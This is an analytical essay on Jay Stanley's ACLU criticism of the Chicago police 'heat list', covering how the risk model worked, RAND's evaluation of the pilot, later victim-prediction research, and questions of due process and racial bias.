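# Jay Stanley on predictive policing and the Chicago police "heat list"

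## How the Chicago list worked and what Stanley objected to in 2014

Predictive policing uses statistics to estimate where crime will happen, or who will take part in it or be a victim of it, so that police can act first. Most programs focus on places, but person-based predictive policing picks out individuals. The Chicago Police Department tried the person-based approach in a 2013 pilot with a Strategic Subject List (SSL), which officers nicknamed the "heat list". The first version held 426 names. Police visited some of these people at home, warned them about their behaviour and offered them help.

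Jay Stanley is a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where he works on privacy and technology and, according to the ACLU, edits its Free Future blog. On 25 February 2014 he published a post about the list, *Chicago Police “Heat List” Renews Old Fears About Government Flagging and Tagging*. He later extended its criticisms to programs in Fresno and New Orleans. He had no inside knowledge of the Chicago program and worked mainly from two press reports, both of which opened with the same young man.

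### Robert McDaniel

In July 2013 Barbara West, the police commander for the Austin district on Chicago's West Side, called unannounced on Robert McDaniel, who was 22. Jeremy Gorner described the visit in the Chicago Tribune article *Chicago police use ‘heat list’ to prevent violence* (2013). West told McDaniel she had a folder on him in her office and knew his best friend had been killed the year before. She warned him that the same could happen to him, and that he would face the consequences if he committed any more crimes. Christopher Mallette of the John Jay College of Criminal Justice, who went door to door with her, offered people job training, drug counselling and better housing. Chicago police later called these visits custom notifications.

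Stanley wrote that McDaniel, the man in the Tribune story, had no criminal arrests, but Gorner reported several, on suspicion of gambling, drug possession and domestic battery, and one misdemeanor conviction. McDaniel had no gun offences, however, as Matt Stroud noted in *The minority report* (2014), the Verge article that prompted Stanley's post. Stanley's error matters because the first model ranked people by whom police had arrested them with, so a person with no arrests would have had no links to count. Gorner thought McDaniel had probably made the list because police had once arrested him on a marijuana charge with a childhood friend who was shot dead in 2012.

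McDaniel gave a much longer account of what followed in The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021). He said police began hanging around the shop where he worked and questioning his managers about him. One day officers had the owner open a safe, found a little marijuana and some rolling papers, and charged McDaniel with possession. His neighbours, who had seen the police come to his house and leave without him, decided he was an informer. Friends stopped talking to him. Some time after a German film crew filmed him for a documentary, a man in a car shot him in the knee. In August 2020 two gunmen ambushed him in an alley. McDaniel blames both shootings on the belief that he was an informer.

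Parts of this are hard to check. McDaniel could not give a date for the first shooting, The Verge could not confirm its details from police documents, and the police declined to discuss his case. A surveillance video shows the second shooting but not the motive. The rumour has better support, because McDaniel told Gorner in 2013, years before the shootings, that he feared his neighbours would take him for a police snitch. By his own account, talking to reporters and film-makers to clear his name also did some of the damage, because the cameras made people more suspicious.

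### From arrest records to 426 names

The idea behind the list came from the work of Yale sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who had found that homicide victims on the West Side often had past arrests in common with other shooting victims. He compared the danger to sharing needles, and told Gorner that a person becomes exposed "even if you're not actively doing anything". Chicago police had already tried a cruder method. Black America Web (2012) reported that the department's fugitive unit was giving "heat-index numbers" to people whom police had stopped or arrested with a murder victim in the past two years, or who were two steps removed from a victim.

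The Illinois Institute of Technology used a federal grant to turn this into a statistical model. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation of the pilot by RAND Corporation researchers, describes version 1.0 as having only two inputs. The first was the number of first-degree co-arrest links, meaning people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims. The second was the number of second-degree links, which run through one person in between. Suppose police arrest Adam with Ben, and on another day arrest Ben with Carl, and somebody then kills Carl. Ben has a first-degree link to a homicide victim, and Adam has a second-degree link, though he may never have met Carl.

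The institute's team counted each person's links over the previous five years and gave recent ones more weight. It then fitted a quadratic curve, so that each further link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. For some people with many links, the curve gave odds of being killed within two years that were thousands of times those of the general public. Saunders and colleagues attributed these figures more to the curve-fitting than to any real difference in risk. The remedy was to cap scores at "500+".

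The scores then went to the department's Deployment Operations Center, where staff reviewed them alongside what officers knew about the people. Each district was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers plus everyone at "500+". But staff made changes, and some districts had few people with very high scores. So the 426 people on the list police issued on 26 March 2013 were not the city's 426 highest scorers. Their average score was about 269.

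The model estimated a person's risk of being killed, not whether he or she would shoot anyone, but most of the coverage missed this distinction. Gorner, reporting the department's view, described the people on the list as most prone to violence "either as a perpetrator or victim". Stroud wrote of Chicago's 400 most dangerous people, and Stanley repeated the phrase. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that the police term "party to violence" covers both the victim and the offender in a shooting, so the term obscures the same distinction. Version 1.0 did not measure whether people at high risk of being shot are also more likely to shoot, though that may well be true.

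Jacobi Herring, another man on the list, may have been in great danger without being dangerous himself. Police had arrested him only a handful of times, mostly on suspicion of trespassing and gang loitering. But four people once arrested with him were also on the list, and a fifth was killed in March 2013. That August a gunman killed Herring, who was 21, as he walked home from a party. His uncle told Gorner that Herring had never been a shooter.

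### Guilt by association

In February 2014, Stanley knew little about how the list worked. He saw it as another case of officials applying a formula to personal data to judge how dangerous someone is, and he cited as precedents the terrorist watch lists, police gang lists and CAPPS II, an airline passenger screening program proposed early in the George W. Bush administration. His main objection doesn't depend on how the formula works. He argued that even if the statistics are valid and certain things about a person's life really do raise their risk of crime, flagging them may still amount to guilt by association if they stay innocent. It is unfair, he wrote, for people to suffer "punishments and disadvantages" because of the groups they belong to or what others in similar circumstances tend to do.

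He illustrated this with a man whose credit rating fell because other customers of a store where he shopped had poor repayment histories. The story closely matches one in ABC News' *'GMA' Gets Answers*, but in that report American Express cut the man's credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800, not his rating. ABC News reported that the company soon changed the policy, and that its representatives were to tell customers that where they shopped had never been the only reason for a cut.

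Not everybody thought American Express had done wrong. The writer Megan McArdle, whom Mother Jones' *AMEX Redux* (2009) quoted at length, replied that lenders keep bad risks out by identifying people whose shopping patterns point to financial trouble, and that critics can't have it both ways. If Stanley's sentence is taken literally, he was condemning any lender who does this, and also every insurer who charges young drivers more. He doesn't seem to have meant it so broadly, because later in the post he allowed that research on the "epidemiology of violence" could be valuable as part of a public health approach to crime.

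The argument therefore has to be about the burdens of being on the list, and probably about one in particular, harsher treatment for the same offence. Miles Wernick, the engineer who led the modelling, told Stroud that his method resembled the way medicine had identified smoking as a risk factor for lung cancer. Plenty of smokers never get the disease, but smoking greatly raises the risk. Nobody calls that guilt by association, because a doctor who warns a smoker takes nothing away from him. But the Chicago police would warn people on the list that even the most petty offence would bring the full force of the law down on them, Gorner reported. If two men committed the same small offence, one could get the harsher response because somebody had killed his friend. Stanley's objection holds in that case, and better statistics would not weaken it.

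The objection gets stronger when the relative risks are converted to absolute ones. Black America Web reported a murder rate of 1,865 per 100,000 among the fugitive unit's "hot people" in one West Side district, against 14.5 for the whole city. That is nearly 130 times the city's rate, but it means more than 98 in every 100 of them were not murdered. Saunders and colleagues also note that a "very high risk" person might face a 1% chance of homicide per year. They mention the criminologist Richard Berk's reply that wrongly flagging someone as a future offender is likely to do less harm than missing a real one. That depends on what follows the flag, since a false positive does little harm if it only brings an offer of job training, but considerably more if it brings years of police attention.

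But even help can be a burden when police deliver it. McDaniel's neighbours turned on him because they saw police come to his door, and what the visitors had offered him inside made no difference.

### More names and closer watching

Stanley also asked why police would stop at 400 names rather than list 4,000 or 40,000. He asked why they wouldn't rate every citizen from 1 to 100 and let officers see the number floating over each person's head through Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer display. His argument had more support than he could have known, though arguments of this kind are often weak. The data that police gave to Saunders and colleagues covered 873,281 people with arrest histories and included the institute's risk scores. Of those people, 17,754 had at least one first- or second-degree link to a homicide victim. Much of the scoring was therefore already done,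 and a cut-off kept the list short. Later versions of the list did cover hundreds of thousands of people.

Stanley argued that flagging someone can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. There are so many laws, some of them complicated and obscure, that anyone the authorities watch closely enough is far more likely to be caught breaking one. The offence then makes the flag look justified. McDaniel's possession charge fits this pattern, if his account is right. He told The Verge that the police were looking for shooters and all they found was "a little bit of weed".

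The mechanism works only on outcomes that police themselves produce, such as arrests, a limit Stanley didn't discuss. A forecast that somebody will be killed can't come true merely because officers look harder. Upturn, a research group that studies technology and civil rights, concluded from this problem that arrest rates alone are not enough to judge what the heat list did, and that victim surveys or treatment records for gunshot wounds might help. If the snitch rumour did lead to the shootings of McDaniel, the visit itself created the danger. That would be a different and worse kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, which Stanley didn't anticipate in his post.

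### Secrecy, testing and "a reason you're there"

Stanley thought that ideally every aspect of the program, and certainly the algorithm, would be public, except for the names and personal data of the people flagged. Police offered much less. They refused Stroud's records request for the list, saying its release could endanger lives, and Wernick would not share specific details of the algorithm.

Published accounts of what went into the model disagree, so an outsider's confusion is understandable. Police officials told Gorner about rap sheets, parole status, and weapons and drug arrests. Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?* found that an initial version described at a 2014 police conference had variables such as age at most recent arrest and gang affiliation. Saunders and colleagues describe only two counts of links. Stanley wrote that the database drew on disturbance calls and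 reports of suspicious persons, but Stroud had mentioned those in connection with maps of risky neighbourhoods, and had described the list as based mostly on arrest and conviction records.

Stanley asked whether the police would check if their predictions came true or search for discriminatory effects. He saw no sign that they would, and he thought police often had little inclination to test "their new toys and gizmos". He was too pessimistic on one count, because Saunders and colleagues had been interviewing district commanders since October 2013, four months before he wrote. But they were studying the list's effect on gun violence, and they state that they did not evaluate the validity or reliability of the model. On discrimination, Wernick told Stroud that the algorithm used no racial or neighbourhood information. That does not answer Stanley's question about effects, because a formula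 can leave race out and still produce a list made up mostly of people from one group.

Commander Steven Caluris defended the list by saying, "If you end up on that list, there's a reason you're there." Stanley found this logic circular, since the question was whether the reasons were good ones, and "genuinely frightening" from a police officer talking about guilt and innocence. Caluris's remark is true in the limited sense that the names were not chosen at random. McDaniel, for example, was apparently listed because a friend had died.

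Stanley hardly discusses whether police should tell people they are on the list or give them a way to appeal. He also says little about race, beyond his one question about discriminatory effects. A colleague made the civil rights case more fully two days later, in the ACLU's *When Big Data Becomes a Civil Rights Problem* (2014). The colleague argued that the list was a privacy problem, because police were using personal information to make secret determinations, and also a civil rights problem, because of the potential for racial discrimination and police abuse. Alongside Chicago, the colleague discussed E-Verify, a government database that employers use to check immigration status and that wrongly marks some legal immigrants as ineligible to work. The colleague also promoted a set of civil rights principles for "big data", which the ACLU had endorsed with other groups and which include an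 end to high-tech profiling.

### Help or surveillance

Stanley accepted that the line between helping "at-risk youth" and stigmatising them could be a fine one. For him the key question was whether a flag would bring a person good things, like support and chances to escape crime, or bad things, like surveillance and prejudicial encounters with the police. He feared it would bring the bad things. There was little evidence yet, since police had personally visited fewer than 60 of the people on the list, according to a source who spoke to Stroud.

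McDaniel received the offer and the warning in the same visit. In 2013 he told Gorner that he was considering the offer because he had a two-year-old daughter and another child on the way. Years later, a reporter from The Verge reunited him with Charles Perry, a community worker who had stood on McDaniel's porch in 2013, and Perry again offered to help him find work or training. McDaniel said no. He saw Perry's help as part of the system that had put him on the list, and he did not trust it.

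## Whether the Chicago predictions were accurate and prevented shootings

McDaniel was one of 426 people on the list. Saunders and colleagues followed the whole group from March 2013 to March 2014 and found no sign that being on the list made anyone safer. But police did record more contacts with the listed people and arrested more of them for shootings.

### How RAND tested the pilot

The best test would have been to randomly choose which people with high scores went on the list, but Chicago police were unwilling to do that. Comparing people just above the cut-off score with people just below it would also have worked well if staff had not changed the list by hand. Because of those changes, many people with high scores never made the list, which gave the researchers a comparison group.

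Saunders and colleagues drew their comparison group from the 17,754 arrestees who had at least one link to a homicide victim. Most of these people were unlike those on the list, and their average risk score was about 30, compared with 269 for the list. The researchers therefore used age, race, arrest history, past police contacts, links and score to estimate each person's probability, p, of being listed, and gave each unlisted person a weight of p/(1 − p). Someone with a 50% chance of being listed counted as one person, while someone with a 10% chance counted as one-ninth of a person. The weighted group provided about as much information as 273 unweighted people. It closely matched the list on age and arrests, but its average score was still lower, at 209, and the researchers adjusted for that difference in their final estimates.

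Weighting can't correct for factors missing from the data. Police staff used officers' knowledge of people to choose the names. If they favoured men whom officers already suspected of shootings, those men would probably have had more shooting arrests even without the list. Saunders and colleagues accept that their method reduces bias but doesn't eliminate it.

### No fewer victims

Three of the 405 people who died by homicide in Chicago that year were on the list. Saunders and colleagues compared the listed people with the weighted group on the following outcomes. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the list had no effect.

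| Outcome within a year | Likelihood relative to comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Murder victim | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Shooting victim | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Murder arrest | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Shooting arrest | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Any arrest | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| At least one contact card | 1.48 | 0.007 |
| Any recorded police contact | 1.39 | 0.01 |

Police fill out a contact card to record a stop or conversation, whether or not it leads to an arrest. Some of the rise in cards may have come from officers recording more of the encounters they were already having, because they knew their commanders wanted contact with these people.

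Saunders and colleagues' estimates for victims are too imprecise to show whether the list protected people or endangered them. Given the standard error, the estimate for the risk of being shot is consistent with anything from a fall of about 60% to a rise of about 75%.

The researchers also looked for a citywide effect, using monthly homicide counts going back to January 2004. Homicides fell by about 3.9 a month when the list was introduced. But the researchers also ran placebo tests with false, earlier start dates, and every date from October 2012 to March 2013 gave a bigger fall, between 4.1 and 6.3 a month. Homicides were therefore already falling before the list existed. The test could also hardly have detected a real benefit, because Chicago averaged 38 homicides a month and saving all three of the listed people who died that year would have made no visible difference.

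The list most likely had no effect because the police barely had a program for using it. The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 police districts and sat in on COMPSTAT meetings, where commanders answer to their superiors for crime in their areas. In more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations they watched, nobody mentioned the list. When superiors did give guidance, it included finding ways to detain listed people for long periods, rather than arresting them for minor offences that would see them released at once. Commanders had no specific instructions about what to do with the names. Most told their officers to contact the people listed, either by visiting their homes or by talking to them if they happened to see them. Visits like West's to McDaniel, where someone from a non-profit came along, were a formal part of the pilot in only one district, which had under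 5% of the listed people.

RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016), a commentary for general readers, summarized the result as "It didn't work." It also said that police provided no services and instead increased surveillance and arrests. This second claim goes slightly beyond the evidence, because Saunders and colleagues could not track whether anyone received services, and the overall rise in arrests was not statistically significant.

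### Nine arrests for shootings

Police arrested nine of the listed people for shootings, compared with five people in the matched comparison group. The figure of 2.88 comes from these arrests, and because there were so few, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers also tested four other measures of gun violence. The simplest correction for running five tests raises the p-value to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference may be due to chance.

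If the effect is real, one possible explanation is that the list somehow made people more violent. Saunders and colleagues considered this and thought it unlikely. They had dates for the shootings behind only five of the nine arrests. Four of those five happened after the list came out, but so did 60 of the 68 dated shootings in the wider pool of arrestees. They also heard nothing in their interviews about a surge of shootings by people on the list.

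Another possibility is that closer police attention led to the arrests. The researchers tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, in this case police contact. Being listed led to more contact, but contact was almost unrelated to whether police arrested a person for a shooting (a coefficient of 0.024, compared with 1.06 for being on the list).

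Saunders and colleagues offer an explanation from the police, who said they looked at the people on the list as possible suspects when there was a shooting. A detective can do that without stopping anyone in the street, which would explain why the arrests had so little to do with contact. If staff had picked men for the list who were already under suspicion, that could also explain it.

This partly supports Stanley's warning about a self-fulfilling prophecy. He was right that a flag would bring closer police attention. But he expected police to find violations of obscure or petty laws, and the study gives no clear evidence that listed people had more arrests overall. The pilot may have had a shorter loop, in which police look at a man because he is on the list and, if they arrest him for a shooting, the arrest counts as a correct prediction. Whether that is unjust depends on whether he was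 the shooter. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the list "may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators", but they counted arrests, not convictions, so they could not know whether police had the right men.

### The people who were wrongly flagged

Within a year, 29 of the 426 people on the list (6.8%) were victims of a shooting or were arrested for one. The other 397 were false positives according to police records, though a few of them may have shot somebody without being arrested. In the early 2010s, fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest, according to *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022).

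The model still identified people at unusual risk. Listed people were about twice as likely to be involved in a shooting as other arrestees with links to homicide victims, whose rate was about 3%. The rate among arrestees with no such links was 0.2%. But about 93 in 100 listed people were not involved in a shooting.

By 2015 the developers at the Illinois Institute of Technology were on version 4, and they said that 29% of the top 400 people had been involved in gun violence over 18 months. Saunders and colleagues report this figure but did not test it. A rate of 29% means 116 people were correctly flagged and 284 wrongly. Spread evenly over the 18 months, that is about 19% a year, nearly three times the rate in the pilot. If the developers counted arrests as involvement, some of the improvement might come from police using the list to look for suspects.

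Deaths were much rarer than shootings. Three of the 426 people on the list were murdered that year, a rate of 0.7%. Saunders and colleagues describe that as 233 times the risk of the average Chicago resident, but their comparison is with residents who had no criminal record, about 3 in 100,000 of whom died by homicide. Compared with the whole city, which had 405 homicides among some 2.7 million people, the rate was about 47 times as high. Even the larger multiple is compatible with a low risk, because homicide was so rare in the comparison group.

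The list also missed 402 of the 405 people who were killed. Of those 402, 64 had co-arrest links to an earlier victim, 253 had an arrest record but no links, and 85 had no arrest record. Stanley had asked why police would stop at 400 names. Listing all 17,754 people with such links would have covered 67 of the 405 victims, about 17%, and flagged more than 17,600 people who were not killed.

Chicago police dismissed the evaluation, saying that they had more than doubled the list's accuracy since the pilot and would start offering better help. RAND replied that doubling the accuracy would put six future victims on the list instead of three, and that a program that prevented 30% of those deaths would save fewer than two people a year. The 30% was generous, since it came from a study of former offenders returning to prison, not of people being killed. RAND also calculated that cutting the city's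 homicides by 5%, or 21 deaths, would require the list to be ten times as accurate and prevention to be five times as effective. The fivefold figure can't be right if the starting point is 30%, because five times that is 150%. A list ten times as accurate would include 30 future victims, and a program would need to save 70% of them, which is still far beyond anything in the evidence RAND cited.

### Predicting victims by machine learning

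Heller and colleagues used far more data than the pilot's designers did. They turned 20 years of Chicago police records into 1,411 measures of each person's background, arrests, victimisations and associates. They then trained a gradient boosting model on the earlier years. This kind of model adds up a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They tested the model by predicting who among 327,181 people with recent police contact would be shot in the 18 months from April 2018.

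The researchers chose to predict victims because arrests depend partly on what police decide to do, whereas nearly everyone with a gunshot wound ends up in the records, since Illinois requires health workers to report such wounds. Predicting victims also removes the feedback loop that may have inflated the pilot's results.

Of the 500 people the model ranked at highest risk, 83 (16.6%) were shot, which is 106 times the rate for the city. They made up only 2% of Chicago's 4,244 shooting victims in the period. A third of all victims had too little police contact to get a score.

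These figures cast doubt on a claim that police were making in 2016. They said that three out of four of that year's shooting victims were on a heat list of more than 1,000 people. RAND reported the claim but warned that nobody had independently verified it. At the rate Heller and colleagues counted, Chicago had about 1,400 shooting victims every six months, and three-quarters of that is about 1,060. Even if the list had held 2,000 names, more than half of the people on it would have had to be shot within half a year. Perhaps the police were also counting people with lower scores.

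Co-arrest links, the only data version 1.0 used, added little. When Heller and colleagues removed all information about a person's associates, the model did about as well as before, probably because the person's own arrest history contained much of the same information. Removing that history made the predictions worse by a larger amount. Simpler methods also did fairly well. An ordinary regression on ten measures found 419 victims among the 4,244 people it ranked as highest-risk, compared with 486 for the full model.

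The results on race give no simple answer to Stanley's question about discriminatory effects. The model did not overstate the average risk of Black people in the data, and leaving race out of the model made almost no difference. But a list of the 4,244 people at highest risk would be overwhelmingly Black men, most of them young, with almost no women. Heller and colleagues decline to call this fair or unfair, because fairness depends on what the list is for and how people would otherwise be chosen.

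They argue much more firmly that police should not use such predictions to decide whom to pursue. The model predicts who will be shot, and they have no way to know how well it identifies people who shoot others. Most of its flags are also wrong, and they argue that a mistake does far more harm in policing than in a social program. They add that even an offer of help needs care because it can stigmatise people or put them in danger, as McDaniel believes happened to him.

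### When the flag brings a job offer

A related model had already helped to choose men for the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, or READI Chicago, which the anti-poverty non-profit Heartland Alliance ran in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. READI offered 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy, in which men practised noticing and changing the quick, angry thoughts that can turn an argument into a shooting. Nobody gave the police information about the men selected using the model.

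Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, tested the program with a randomised trial, which Chicago police had refused to do for theirs. From August 2017 to March 2020 they randomly assigned 2,456 men either to be offered a place or to a control group, whose members could look for help elsewhere. The model identified some of the men, local outreach workers referred others, and a smaller number came from jails and prisons. The men were in real danger, with 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men in the control group over 20 months.

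Bhatt and colleagues had decided in advance to judge the program by an average of three measures: shooting and homicide victimisations, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. Participants did slightly better on this average than similar men in the control group, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, which would be a very large effect if it held up, but the p-value was 0.13 after correction for testing three measures. Victimisations fell by 12% and arrests for other serious violence rose by 11%, and either change could also easily be due to chance.

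Bhatt and colleagues still consider the program promising, because shootings cost society so much that even a modest reduction would pay for it. They estimate benefits of at least four times the cost, with a p-value of 0.03. That estimate depends heavily on shootings and homicides, including the drop in arrests that did not pass the stricter test. The pandemic also cut recruitment short and interrupted the work. The researchers planned a further analysis at 40 months. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's project page, *Community Violence Intervention*, lists a report from November 2025 but no results from that analysis.

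The men the algorithm picked come closest to the case Stanley hoped for, in which a flag brings support and no police attention. Only 37% of them started the program, compared with 78% of the men outreach workers referred. Outreach workers could not find many of the algorithm's picks, and some of those they found were wary or already had jobs. Bhatt and colleagues detected no significant effect in this group, but so few men took part that the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

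Among the outreach workers' referrals, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% (corrected p = 0.03) and victimisations fell by 43% (corrected p = 0.08). The outreach workers evidently knew things that police records left out, because the men they referred had lower risk scores than the men the algorithm picked but were involved in gun violence at about the same rate. The model may have been useful too, since the improvement came mainly from referred men who also had high risk scores. Bhatt and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and can't say why the combination worked better.

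## How the Chicago list grew, how police used it and why it ended

The list grew much as Stanley had feared in 2014. By July 2018 Chicago police had risk scores for 399,412 people, equal to about 15% of the city's population, though some of them lived elsewhere. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that everyone police had arrested at least once in a four-year period got a score, whatever the offence, so even an arrest for speeding counted. Gunshot victims who had never been arrested could not get a score, because police had no identification number for them.

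Police still used shorter lists for some purposes and often spoke of about 1,400 people at the highest risk. But a spokesman also said people came "on our radar" at a score of 250 out of 500. In *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, an analysis for Upturn, Posadas (2017) counted 287,404 people above that score, or 72% of everyone in the data police had released. Chicago magazine reported that only 3.6% of the people in those data had been involved in a shooting or murder.

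### What went into a score

Version 1.0 had counted only links to homicide victims. Version 5, the last to carry the SSL name, and version 6, the CVRM, estimated a person's chance of becoming a party to violence in the next 18 months. Both used:

- the number of times the person had been a shooting victim
- the number of times the person had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- age at latest arrest
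- arrests for violence and for weapons offences
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling

Version 5 also used narcotics arrests and gang affiliation, which version 6 dropped.

The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) estimated how much each input to version 5 mattered. Scores fell by about 40 points for every decade of age. A history of being shot or assaulted predicted involvement in future shootings much better than arrests for domestic violence, weapons or drugs did, and gang affiliation hardly affected the score. Posadas found that age alone accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores.

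Posadas also found 126,904 people with no recorded arrest or victimisation, of whom 88,592 scored above 250. This seems to contradict the rule that only arrested people got scores, though the released data may have covered only certain kinds of arrest. Many people seem to have scored above 250 mainly because they were young.

Stanley's main objection in 2014, guilt by association, also still applied. After calculating each person's score, the model adjusted it to reflect the scores of people arrested with them. South Side Weekly asked Miles Wernick, the model's designer, about a teenager who had the maximum score of 500. The boy had four drug arrests and had recently been beaten up, but police had never arrested him for violence or a gun offence. Wernick looked him up and said that a relatively high number of people arrested with him had been involved in shootings.

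The Chicago Office of Inspector General treated the co-arrest count as obsolete by version 5. But in a 2024 talk, John Hollywood, one of the RAND researchers who evaluated the pilot, described a similar adjustment in version 6 (Hollywood, in *Person-Based Predictive Policing*). The designers had probably stopped counting links as an input but still used them to correct the result. Wernick reasoned that people who commit crimes together face similar dangers, and that which of them has been shot more often is partly luck. That makes sense for finding future victims, but the adjustment also means that a boy could get the top score largely because of other people.

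Many of the scores were also out of date. Wernick said that events of the past few months mattered most, but police did not update SSL scores between August 2016 and the launch of the CVRM in January 2019. Some records were wrong, including ones that showed people committing crimes after they had died, though such errors affected few people. A more widespread problem was that the models counted arrests without checking whether they led to convictions, so people who were acquitted kept the points from their arrests.

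### What police did with the scores

In August 2017 a police spokesman told Chicago magazine that the list "is not used for enforcement". Jonathan Lewin, the deputy chief in charge of it, told South Side Weekly that police used it only for custom notifications. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found several other uses. A score could be one of ten criteria for choosing people for a program in which police and prosecutors worked together to convict and imprison repeat offenders. The list was also part of the department's strategy against gangs. From March 2015 officers mentioned scores in arrest reports, although Posadas noted they had been told not to. Everyone in the department could look up the scores, even if their work didn't require it.

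Outside agencies received information about the scores, although senior police staff told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that none had access. The county sheriff received scores under a 2015 agreement and used them partly for a voluntary anti-violence program for people in custody. Prosecutors sometimes got records that included defendants' scores. The mayor's office got emails about the previous day's shootings, and some of the emails mentioned whether a victim or offender had a score. Staff at the outside agencies said they had received no guidelines for using the information.

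Custom notifications could also lead to harsher treatment, because department policy was to seek "the highest possible charges" against anyone in the program whom police later arrested. The score helped decide who received a notification and so became subject to this policy, though Lewin argued that any heavier penalty came from a person's own criminal record, not from the score. Chicago magazine reported that in 2016 police attempted 1,024 notifications and completed 558, while only 26 people attended a meeting where officials and social workers offered help.

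Other evidence that police used the list for enforcement is weaker. Police said that 280 people with scores were among those they arrested in four gang raids in 2016. By then almost anyone with a recent arrest had a score, so this doesn't prove that the scores led police to them. But The New York Times reported that police had used scores to guide large roundups.

Hollywood thinks the program caused needless public fear. He argued in his talk that the models largely predicted victims, and that police never managed to make them part of their operations. He cited Stroud's Verge article as an example of coverage that spread this fear, but accepted that early talk of a "bad guy list" and the lack of detail about the model may have contributed to it.

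Hollywood may be right about the scale of the harm. The Chicago Office of Inspector General listed ways police could use the scores, but it did not count how many people faced a harsher charge or tougher prosecution because of their score. Still, his own slides list having officers stop people on the SSL "when noticed" as one of two actions that emerged from the program. His finding that police had little guidance is also less reassuring because every officer could see the scores.

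Officers often misunderstood the scores, too. One district commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were gang members. Police had confirmed only 16.3% as members. Counting associates would bring the total closer to the commander's estimate, but the intelligence officer was still badly wrong. An officer who believed this could easily mistake a likely victim for a likely gunman. If the models mostly predicted victims, as Hollywood says, it is even harder to justify seeking the highest charges against the people they flagged.

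### Notice and the right to object

Police told people about the list when they visited them, but had no procedure for notifying everyone else or for letting people challenge a score or get off the list. In February 2017, the Illinois attorney general's office found that police had broken the state's freedom of information law by refusing a Chicago Sun-Times request for the list. *Police Assign 'Heat Score' To 398,000 People To Track Violence* (Ali, 2017) reported the release that followed in May. The data had no names, and police still withheld the full algorithm. The Sun-Times and three independent journalists sued for the algorithm in June.

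Lewin told South Side Weekly that police had kept the inputs secret because a gang might use them to work out which of its rivals were vulnerable. He still considered this a real threat, but thought openness outweighed it. Karen Sheley of the ACLU of Illinois laughed at the explanation and said police should release the rest. The release allowed outsiders to study the program but did little for the people on the list. The teenager with the score of 500 could not have learned the reason for his score from the data, which left out the adjustment for people arrested with him.

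People on the heat list were arguably entitled to more procedural protection under the Constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from depriving people of liberty without due process, which usually includes notice and a chance to be heard. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, judges weigh the person's interest against the government's, taking into account the risk of error and how much extra safeguards would help. A federal court in Oregon applied this test to the no-fly list in *Latif v. Holder* and ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and why, even though national security was at stake.

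Chicago's safeguards were weaker than those for the no-fly list, which at least had a standard of evidence and a complaints procedure. The government's interest was arguably weaker too, since nobody had shown that scoring people reduced shootings. It is harder to show that a score deprived anyone of liberty at all. A person on the no-fly list can't board a plane, but many people with scores in Chicago may never have felt any effect. The federal courts that cover Illinois don't treat damage to reputation alone as a deprivation of liberty. The argument is strongest for people whose scores helped put them in the notification program, because they faced the highest possible charges if police arrested them again.

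A hearing could have corrected some mistakes, such as an arrest that ended in acquittal, and might have helped people wrongly labelled as gang members. ProPublica found that the police gang database listed 13 people as 118 years old, and that getting a name removed was "all but impossible". But a hearing could not have helped the teenager if his associates really had been involved in shootings. Due process protects people from false information, but Stanley also objects to the use of true information about other people.

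### Race and the data feedback loop

Chicago magazine calculated that 56% of Black men in the city aged 20 to 29 had a score, compared with 23% of Latino men and 6% of white men the same age. A score meant only that police had arrested the person in the past few years, though the magazine took the figures to mean that police considered most young Black men at risk of taking part in violence. The Chicago Office of Inspector General noted that the demographics of the scored population reflected those of arrests in the city.

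Wernick said his tests showed that people at the same risk got the same score, whatever their race. This is plausible, because Heller and colleagues found something similar with their own model. But outsiders couldn't check Wernick's tests, and the tests didn't measure whether the arrests themselves were fair.

Ezekiel Edwards of the ACLU's Criminal Law Reform Project raised that problem in August 2016 in *Predictive Policing Software Is More Accurate at Predicting Policing Than Predicting Crime*. He argued that officers' racially biased decisions become data, and that the resulting predictions contain the same bias and are likely to make unequal treatment worse. This goes further than the self-fulfilling prophecy in Stanley's 2014 post, because in a data feedback loop the new records also change the next prediction.

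Suppose Dan and Eli each carry illegal drugs on one day in five, every year. In one year police stop Dan 20 times and Eli 10 times, because Dan lives where they patrol more. They will find drugs on Dan about four times and on Eli about twice, so Dan will seem to offend twice as often. If police divide the next year's 30 stops in proportion to these arrests, they will again stop Dan 20 times and Eli 10 times, and the results will seem to confirm the prediction that Dan offends more. If they instead spend all 30 stops on Dan, they will arrest him about six times and Eli not at all.

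Only some of Chicago's inputs work like this, chiefly arrests for drugs and weapons. Version 6 dropped narcotics arrests, so it was less exposed than version 5, though Wernick said these arrests had mattered least. The loop also requires new arrests to change the scores, but police did not update the scores for nearly two and a half years. Chicago magazine suspected that scores were sending more officers to neighbourhoods they already patrolled heavily, but couldn't confirm it.

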